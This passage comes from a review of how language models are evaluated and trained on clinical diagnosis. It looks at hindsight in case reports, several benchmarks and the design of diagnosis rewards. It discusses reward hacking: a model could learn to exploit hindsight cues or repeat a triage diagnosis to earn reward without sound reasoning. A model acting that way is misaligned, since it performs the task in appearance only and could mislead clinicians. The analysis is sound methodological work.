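Even some early notes may contain a little hindsight. The researchers collected the emergency doctors' notes at the end of the visit, when the first scans and blood results were available. A doctor who has seen a clot on a scan is likely to write more about a swollen calf than they would have before the scan.

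An early suspicion can mislead a model as well as help it. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, estimate the risk that intensive care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the current evidence the same and changed only the earlier risk estimate they gave it. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's own estimate by an average of 26 percentage points. When the supplied estimate was extreme and pointed the wrong way, the model's average error was 59 points, compared with 33 when it pointed the right way. The study tested numerical risks, not diagnoses, and a larger model might be less affected. Still, a model could plausibly respond similarly to a diagnosis in a nurse's note.

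Brodeur and colleagues could check how much this mattered by rerunning o1 without the presumptive diagnosis. They could also report results separately for patients whose presumptive diagnosis was right and those whose presumptive diagnosis was wrong. If o1 often found the correct diagnosis when the nurse's field contained a different one, that would be strong evidence of diagnostic ability.

The study also included only patients whom doctors later admitted, and nobody knew at triage who those would be. It therefore left out people who went home with unexplained chest pain. A test that included everyone who arrived would contain more minor illnesses and more patients who never get a clear diagnosis.

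### Hospital records from different points in care

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger collection. It contains 25,174 notes on 3,437 patients who visited the emergency room of a large academic hospital between March 2022 and March 2024. The notes include emergency doctors' notes, admission notes, scan reports and discharge summaries.

Some of the notes come from a patient's previous hospital encounter, so you can't tell from the type of document alone whether it contains hindsight. Suppose a man had a heart attack last year and comes back today with a kidney stone. The doctor who wrote last year's discharge summary couldn't have known about the stone. For today's diagnosis, that summary is presentation-time information, while a discharge summary from today's visit would be retrospective text.

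The best of the eight models, GPT-5.2 Thinking, gave the exact diagnosis code for 39.9% of visits and the right broader category, out of 530, for 45.1%. These scores are far lower than o1's in Boston, although both tests used real emergency patients and GPT-5.2 is a newer model. The marking probably explains much of the difference, because o1 had five attempts and got credit for near misses, while GPT-5.2 had to match one code.

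Mehandru and colleagues describe the Boston results as coming from curated cases rather than real-world documentation. That is true of most of the study's experiments, but the emergency experiment took its text directly from patients' records.

For another part of *ER-Reason*, emergency physicians turned 194 of the cases into short exercises, each with three to five possible diagnoses and evidence revealed in stages. After the last stage, GPT-5.2 Thinking ranked the right diagnosis first in 70.1% of cases. When it also read a physician's comment on what the latest finding meant, this rose to 85.6%. The comments added no new facts about the patient, and Mehandru and colleagues suggest that they may have helped partly by pointing the model to the most relevant diagnosis. An author who dwells on the most telling finding in a case report could help a model in a similar way.

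In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on rare diseases in what they call real-world clinical settings. They used a language model to search the notes of 1,000 patients in MIMIC-IV for rare diseases, and four medical students checked the results. They kept a patient only if at least three students agreed that the patient had the disease, which left 145 patients. They then extracted about 128 findings per patient from the discharge summaries and asked five open models to name the disease based on those findings. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the right disease first 20.3% of the time and in its top ten 40.1% of the time.

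The models did badly on those summaries even though most of the people who wrote them would have known the diagnosis, so a low score on hospital records does not prove that the text is free of hindsight. A list of 128 findings covers everything that was wrong with a patient but leaves out details such as timing, and some of the rare diseases may have been old diagnoses unrelated to the hospital stay. GPT-4 had similar trouble with the structured versions of the 5,267 published cases mentioned earlier, ranking the right disease first in 19.2%. The format may therefore have mattered more than whether the patients came from a hospital database or a journal.

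Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, found that a model can do better on hospital records than on public cases. GPT-5 ranked the right rare disease first for 57.8% of 283 patients when it read their hospital records, but for 35.3% of 1,197 public cases that were lists of findings. In another group of patients, their own model, RareSeek-R1, was right for 68.4% when it read the full records and 19.2% when it read only the findings that software had extracted from them.

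These records may also contain information that was not available early in the search for a diagnosis. All the patients had a definitive diagnosis, and Yang and colleagues mention genetic findings and responses to treatment among the signals that a list of findings can miss. Doctors often learn these late in the search, or after it has ended. Making a diagnosis from a record that includes a genetic result is a different task from making one from a triage note.

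The ClinDiag benchmark puts both kinds of case into the same format. Its 4,421 cases include published case reports, emergency cases from an extension of MIMIC-IV and a set of rare diseases. The figures here come from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *The Clinical Reality Check*, a summary that ChatGPT-5.2 wrote, so they are less reliable than the paper's own. Models were right in about 57% to 61% of cases when they read everything at once, and in 29% to 40% when they had to ask for each piece of information. These accuracy figures combine all three groups, so they don't show whether the published cases were easier. Even a separate score for the emergency cases might not be a good measure of how models do on early notes, because the patients' histories presumably come from MIMIC-IV's discharge summaries.

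The highest score on emergency patients comes from *Performance evaluation of large language models*, a retrospective study of 154 patients at a Chinese hospital in early 2025. DeepSeek-V3 gave the right main diagnosis for 90.0% of them, compared with 77.5% for junior emergency doctors. This result adds more to the Boston result if the doctors and models read notes from the patient's arrival than if they read summaries prepared afterwards, and a retrospective study can use either.

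### Why a lower score doesn't measure hindsight

Brodeur and colleagues used the same marking scale for the Boston results and for published cases. On 70 NEJM conferences, the lists from o1-preview, an early version of o1, included the right diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6%, which is 21.5 points higher than o1's score at triage. Hindsight might account for some of this difference, but there are several other possible causes.

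The most obvious explanation for the gap is missing information. A triage record contains a few lines, while a conference presentation usually includes an examination and many test results. When o1 read the admission notes for the same emergency patients, its score rose by 14.5 points, which would reduce the gap to 7 points. Much of what those notes added came from ordinary medical work, such as examining the patient and ordering scans, but they also added the doctors' opinions.

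The patients differ too, since case reports favour unusual ones, who are generally harder to diagnose. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) acknowledges this bias in its own 1,089 published cases. The physicians who took SDBench correctly diagnosed only about 20% of NEJM patients, while the two in Boston listed the correct diagnosis for at least half of ordinary emergency patients at triage. However, the Boston physicians could give five answers per patient, and SDBench allowed only one.

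This difference would tend to lower scores on published cases and hide part of any advantage from hindsight. A model could score the same on a benchmark of published rare-disease cases as on a set of routine notes, even if hindsight made the published cases much easier than they would otherwise have been.

The recorded diagnosis may also be wrong or vague. *ER-Reason* scores models against the diagnosis recorded for the visit, which emergency doctors typically settle on as they decide whether to admit the patient or send them home. Suppose a woman goes home with "abdominal pain" on her record, and three weeks later a surgeon removes her gallbladder because of gallstones. A model that had suggested gallstones would have been right, but a test that used the recorded diagnosis would mark it wrong.

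Such errors can lower a score considerably. Suppose a model correctly identifies the illness in 70% of patients, and the records are correct for 85%. If the two kinds of error are unrelated and the model never makes the same mistake as the record, its measured accuracy will be 0.70 × 0.85, or about 60%, which is about 10 points below its true accuracy.

An uncertain reference diagnosis can also raise a score. A model that reads a doctor's note and is graded against the same doctor's diagnosis can score well by agreeing with the doctor, even when the doctor was wrong. The Boston researchers reduced this problem by having two physicians review the whole record, including what happened after the patient left.

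### Getting the model's answer before the diagnosis

In a prospective test, the model would answer before anyone had established the diagnosis. The Boston experiment wasn't prospective, because the researchers ran the models afterwards on text saved from earlier visits. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one of the cases, a patient with lupus whom the emergency department had previously treated.

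Running a model on the notes later does little harm if the text is unchanged. But records can be edited, and a "presumptive diagnosis" that someone updated on the second day would no longer show only what was known at triage. A prospective test removes that doubt and lets researchers enrol patients as they arrive, before anyone knows who will be admitted or whose case will be interesting.

Randomised trials are also called prospective, because researchers assign physicians to groups and then measure how they do. Mehandru and colleagues contrast the Boston results with less favourable findings from what they call "real-world prospective evaluations". Their examples include randomised trials of physicians working with and without GPT-4. Brodeur and colleagues reused the cases from two of these trials. The cases were all written vignettes that already had agreed answers, six about diagnosis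 and five about treatment decisions, so these two trials can't show how a model does before the diagnosis is known.

Another of their examples is a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health chatbot, which advised too little urgency in 52% of the true emergencies. According to a critique they cite, this test also resembled an exam rather than normal chatbot use. The result is worrying for a product that people consult at home, but it is about judging how urgently someone needs care, not identifying the illness from an early note.

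Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials in patient care. Such a trial could show how accurate a model is on new patients. But if the model scored lower there than on published cases, the trial alone couldn't show how much of the difference was due to hindsight.

### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could isolate the effect of hindsight by extending the writing experiment suggested earlier, in which physicians describe a patient's first day from the same file but only some know the diagnosis. The file would be a saved copy of what the hospital had recorded by the end of that day, including the admission note. Each patient would need two descriptions of equal length, one by a physician who knew the diagnosis and one by a physician who didn't. A model would then diagnose the patient separately from the admission note, each description and the full case report. The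 accuracies in this table are invented to show how the results could be interpreted.

| Text about the same patients | Accuracy | Likely reason for the gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Admission note as written | 40% | |
| First day, described by a writer who doesn't know the diagnosis | 45% | Fuller or clearer account |
| First day, described by a writer who knows the diagnosis | 53% | Hindsight in choosing and presenting the findings |
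| Full report with later findings | 66% | Mostly later information |

In this example, comparing the admission note directly with the full report would show a gap of 26 points, but only 8 of those points come from how knowing the diagnosis affected the writing. Every row uses the same patients and right answers, so the gap can't come from the choice of rare diseases or an unreliable diagnosis code.

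The study would have to be larger than the one in Boston. If the two descriptions of the first day led to different results for a fifth of the patients, researchers would need about 240 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference. They would also need many writers, because one physician's habits could easily be mistaken for the effect of knowing the diagnosis.

This design would miss findings like the darkened skin of the man with POEMS syndrome, because they would appear only in the full report. Researchers could add a version that included such findings but none of the later test results. Any rise in accuracy with that version would show how much it helps to go back to the patient knowing what to look for.

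Even the saved record contains only what staff chose to write down. A recording of the first conversation would preserve complaints that the doctor left out, though it wouldn't include answers to questions that nobody asked. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that ambient AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, could support more realistic studies.

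## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for solving written-up cases?

Developers also train models on case reports and discharge summaries. A model reads a case and names a disease, and a program rewards it if the name matches the confirmed diagnosis. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depends only on the answer, so training could reinforce the use of hindsight cues as readily as sound medical reasoning.

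### How a diagnosis becomes a reward

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, used this method to train DiagAgent, a model that orders tests in the virtual hospital DiagGym before it names a disease. DiagAgent makes five separate attempts at each case. Another language model compares the final diagnosis of each attempt with the one in the patient's record. The full reward is

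R = r_diag + 0.5 × r_exam + r_turn

Here r_diag is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, r_exam measures, from 0 to 1, how well the tests match a reference list, and r_turn is 0.1 if the model finishes within 12 turns. The maximum reward is 1.6, of which 1 comes from the diagnosis. Training then makes the choices in higher-scoring attempts more likely.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) points out that when the reward depends only on the outcome, every step of a successful attempt gets the same credit. If a model orders a pointless blood test, misreads a scan and then guesses the correct diagnosis, training reinforces all three steps.

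Correct answers with faulty reasons are common enough for this to matter. An early study, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tested a version of GPT-4 that could read images on 207 multiple-choice questions from an NEJM picture quiz. The model got 81.6% right, compared with 77.8% for physicians who couldn't look anything up. Physicians who checked its explanations found flaws in 35.5% of those given with correct answers, mostly in how the model described the image. In one case, it correctly identified malignant syphilis but didn't attribute the two skin lesions in the pictures to the same cause.

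A reward for matching the diagnosis would have given all these roughly 60 answers full marks. The study tested an old model on images, so the percentage may be very different for current models and written cases. A model's explanation also may not show how it reached its answer.

### When the shortcut earns more

Training could favour a strategy that relies on hindsight cues over one that reasons from the patient's findings. Suppose 60% of the training cases contain such cues, and the strategy that relies on them is right in 80% of those cases and 20% of the others. It is then right in 56% of all cases. If the strategy that reasons from the findings is right in 50%, it earns less reward.

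| Strategy | Training cases with cues | Training cases without cues | All training cases | Arrival notes without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on cues | 80% | 20% | 56% | 20% |
| Reason from the findings | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Use cues if present, otherwise reason | 80% | 50% | 68% | 50% |

Relying on cues gives the right diagnosis in 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% of cases, so training favours it over reasoning. If the developer then tests the model on similar case reports, the training will appear to have worked. But on notes without cues, the model will be right only 20% of the time, whereas reasoning would have been right 50% of the time.

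With these accuracies, relying on cues is rewarded more only if more than half the training cases contain them. A developer could therefore change which strategy is rewarded more by removing enough of the obvious cases, even if some cues remained.

Training might not do so much damage, because a capable model might learn the third strategy, which earns the most reward in training and loses no accuracy on arrival notes. But the model would have to recognise when a cue is present, and many cues are ordinary findings. In the earlier example, a mention of itching was informative in a case report but not at the bedside. Suppose a third of arrival notes contain something that looks like a cue, and the model is right in only 20% of those. Its accuracy on all arrival notes would be about 40%, which is worse than reasoning alone but much better than 20%.

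### What training has achieved

Wu and colleagues trained three small models on the case reports in MedCaseReasoning. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, rather than a reward for the diagnosis. The examples came from the reasons each report's authors gave for and against the possible diagnoses. Each model first joined these reasons into continuous prose and was then trained on that prose.

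They measured the model's accuracy on a single attempt and its recall of clinicians' reasoning, which is the average share of a report's stated reasons that also appear in the model's reasoning. The table gives both results before and after training.

| Model | Recall of reasoning | Accuracy, 897 case reports | Accuracy, 302 NEJM conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedReason-8B | 40.7% → 52.2% | 24.8% → 30.3% | 16.9% → 17.9% |
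| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% → 48.5% | 16.1% → 27.8% | 7.0% → 16.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.4% → 48.6% | 17.4% → 24.9% | 7.0% → 12.9% |

All three models improved on new case reports. The average relative gain in accuracy was about 41%, counting a model as correct if at least one of its ten attempts was right. The relative gain in recall was about 29%. The paper's abstract swaps these two figures, which doesn't match its results table.

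Wu and colleagues take the gains on the NEJM conferences as evidence that the training generalises. Llama's accuracy on these cases more than doubled, but MedReason-8B, which had already been trained in medical reasoning, got only about three more right. The conferences come from a different source and are often much longer, so the models probably learned more than the habits of particular journals. But the conference cases were also written up after the diagnosis was known, so a model that had learned to use hindsight cues could improve on them too.

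Qiu and colleagues did use the diagnosis as a reward. They tested DiagAgent on 750 new hospital stays, with DiagGym supplying the test results. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses after each kind of training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 25.6 | 34.9 |
| Imitation of 1,000 example cases | 36.1 | 32.0 | 35.5 |
| Imitation of the full training set | 45.3 | 47.1 | 47.6 |
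| 1,000 examples, then diagnosis reward | 60.4 | 52.5 | 58.3 |
| 1,000 examples, then diagnosis and test rewards | 61.5 | 53.3 | 62.7 |

The diagnosis reward raised accuracy by 20 to 24 points over training on the 1,000 examples alone, and it also did better than imitating the full training set. But the overlap between the tests the models chose and the reference tests hardly changed. Its F1 score went from 35.4% to 32.8% for the smaller Qwen, from 34.4% to 34.8% for Llama and from 35.6% to 35.4% for the larger Qwen. The smaller Qwen's average number of turns per case also fell from 8.4 to 4.5.

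The models may have learned to interpret results better, or to stop once they had enough evidence. They may also have learned how this hospital words its diagnoses. The same pattern would appear if they had learned to infer more of the diagnosis from the opening history, which a language model had prepared from the discharge notes. HINDAUDIT showed how much such histories can reveal. Running DiagAgent on the history alone, before and after training, would help distinguish these explanations.

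Qiu and colleagues also tested the largest DiagAgent on other kinds of text. It was right in 53.9% of 631 recent case reports, compared with 49.5% for the best of the other systems. It scored 64.9% against 57.5% on 379 transcribed medical records, mostly from outpatient care, and 76.4% against 76.1% on 497 synthetic cases. They don't give the untrained model's scores on these texts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training contributed. Some of the outpatient notes may date from before the diagnosis, but a language model prepared each opening from the whole record.

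### Do the gains carry over to early notes?

No published study seems to have trained a model on written-up cases and then measured the gain on notes written at arrival. The harm in the hypothetical example is therefore only a prediction.

A model rewarded for solving written-up cases may come to depend on words that arrival records often lack, as the word-based classifier that Zhu and colleagues trained did with words such as "melena". But case reports also contain a lot of real medicine, and a model that learns from them which diseases cause swollen ankles and numb feet should be able to use that knowledge in an emergency department. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, also did well on the triage notes in Boston, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether its training rewarded medical diagnoses.

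To test whether training on discharge summaries helps or harms a model, researchers would need three copies of it: one with no further training, one trained on discharge summaries and one trained on arrival records of the same patients. They would then test all three on arrival notes from new patients. If the copy trained on summaries did worse than the untrained one, the training would have harmed it. If it did better than the untrained copy but worse than the one trained on arrival records, the summaries would be useful but inferior training material.

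### Rewarding the clinician's reasoning

Developers could reward a model for giving the clinicians' reasons as well as their diagnosis. This would make it harder to earn the full reward by guessing. Among the models Wu and colleagues tested, those that gave more of the clinicians' reasons also tended to be more accurate.

However, doctors write the reasoning in a case report after they know the diagnosis. In the case of adult-onset Still's disease mentioned earlier, they argue against Rocky Mountain spotted fever based on the pattern of the rash and fever. That pattern takes time to observe, and a doctor on the first day might reasonably have started treating the infection anyway, because it can kill if treatment is late. A model rewarded for repeating the published argument could learn to dismiss the infection too confidently.

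Recall also doesn't penalise bad reasons, because it counts only the reasons that match the report's. Wu and colleagues give the example of a patient with psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson's disease. After training, Llama correctly diagnosed schizophrenia and covered all three of the report's reasons. But it also ruled out rejection of the liver because the patient's level of tacrolimus, an anti-rejection drug, was low, even though a low level makes rejection more likely. This error didn't lower its recall.

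A model could also raise its recall by writing more. In the study, models that wrote longer reasoning tended to have higher recall (a correlation of 0.79). A developer who rewarded recall would also need to penalise irrelevant and incorrect reasons.

The invited expert's discussion at a CPC would be a better source, because it includes real doubt and sometimes a wrong conclusion. Admission notes also contain reasoning written before the diagnosis was known, though a developer would have to decide how to reward a sensible argument for a disease the patient turned out not to have.

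### Rewarding the choice of tests

DiagAgent's test reward addresses a different weakness, which is that a model can earn the diagnosis reward without investigating properly. The test reward raised overlap with the reference tests by 4 to 11 points and accuracy by another 1 to 4 points.

The reference list has its own hindsight. The tests come from the patient's real record, but a language model that knew the final diagnosis picked out the ones most informative about it and left out routine ones. Suppose a woman with chest pain has a troponin test for a heart attack, a chest X-ray, a D-dimer test for blood clots and a CT scan that shows a clot in her lung. The reference list might contain only the D-dimer and the CT scan. The score for tests is

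r_exam = 2 × (number of tests on both lists) / (number the model ordered + number on the reference list)

A model that orders all four tests scores 2 × 2/(4 + 2) = 0.67, while one that orders only the D-dimer and the CT scan scores 1. The model therefore loses reward for checking whether she is having a heart attack, as a careful doctor would.

Murphy and Saenz tried rewarding each question by how much it reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. They trained a small model on three simulated tasks: reviewing repeat prescriptions, investigating acute illness and adjusting doses. When they rewarded only the outcome, the model often acted after a single question or failed on rare, dangerous cases. In one simulated emergency with abdominal pain, the best strategy was to gather four findings before starting emergency treatment. The model did this when it was rewarded for informative questions,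 but acted after one finding when it was rewarded only for the outcome.

In the investigation task, this credit improved overall results in all three training runs. The evidence on dangerous cases is weak because the test set contained only two of them. The amount of credit also had to be adjusted for each task, because too much made the model ask too many questions.

The method works in a simulator because the researchers know exactly how likely each condition is after each answer. For real patients, a developer would have to estimate those probabilities, perhaps from case reports. Hindsight could then affect the reward as well, because a question about itching could earn credit only because authors tend to mention itching.

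*TrustMed-RL* (2026) uses a simpler rule. If a case includes images, a correct diagnosis earns only a base reward unless the model has obtained a specialist's report on at least one image. The model gets no separate reward for collecting reports, so it can't gain by requesting them and then giving a wrong answer. The rule discourages diagnosing from the opening alone, but a model could still obtain a report, ignore it and rely on a cue.

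*Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) describes an agent trained on retrospective hospital records to recommend treatment. The agent's reward rose while it made fewer requests for information. According to the paper, this is consistent with the agent choosing more useful requests, but it could also have learned patterns in how doctors wrote the records. Testing it on notes written before the treatment decision would help distinguish these explanations.

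### Training on arrival records

Zhu and colleagues recommend building benchmarks from information documented when the patient arrives, and developers could build training data the same way. The model would read the arrival record, and the reward would still depend on the confirmed diagnosis. Li and colleagues trained their small model on such records, but they didn't compare it with one trained on text written after the diagnosis was known.

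A model trained on early records could also learn a shortcut, earning much of the reward by repeating a presumptive diagnosis in the triage note. It would then do worst when that diagnosis was wrong, which is when a doctor most needs a second opinion. Developers could remove the diagnosis from the note, but the rest of the record might still hint at it.

Li and colleagues also found that many early records don't contain enough evidence for the final diagnosis. If a model is rewarded only for one exact answer, its best strategy in these cases is to name the most likely disease. For a patient with a 60% chance of a muscle strain and a 10% chance of a blood clot in the lung, it would answer "muscle strain", although a doctor would want to know about the possible clot. Developers could instead ask for the probability of each disease and reward the model for accuracy. The model would then get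 a higher reward for reporting the 10% chance of a clot than for leaving it out.
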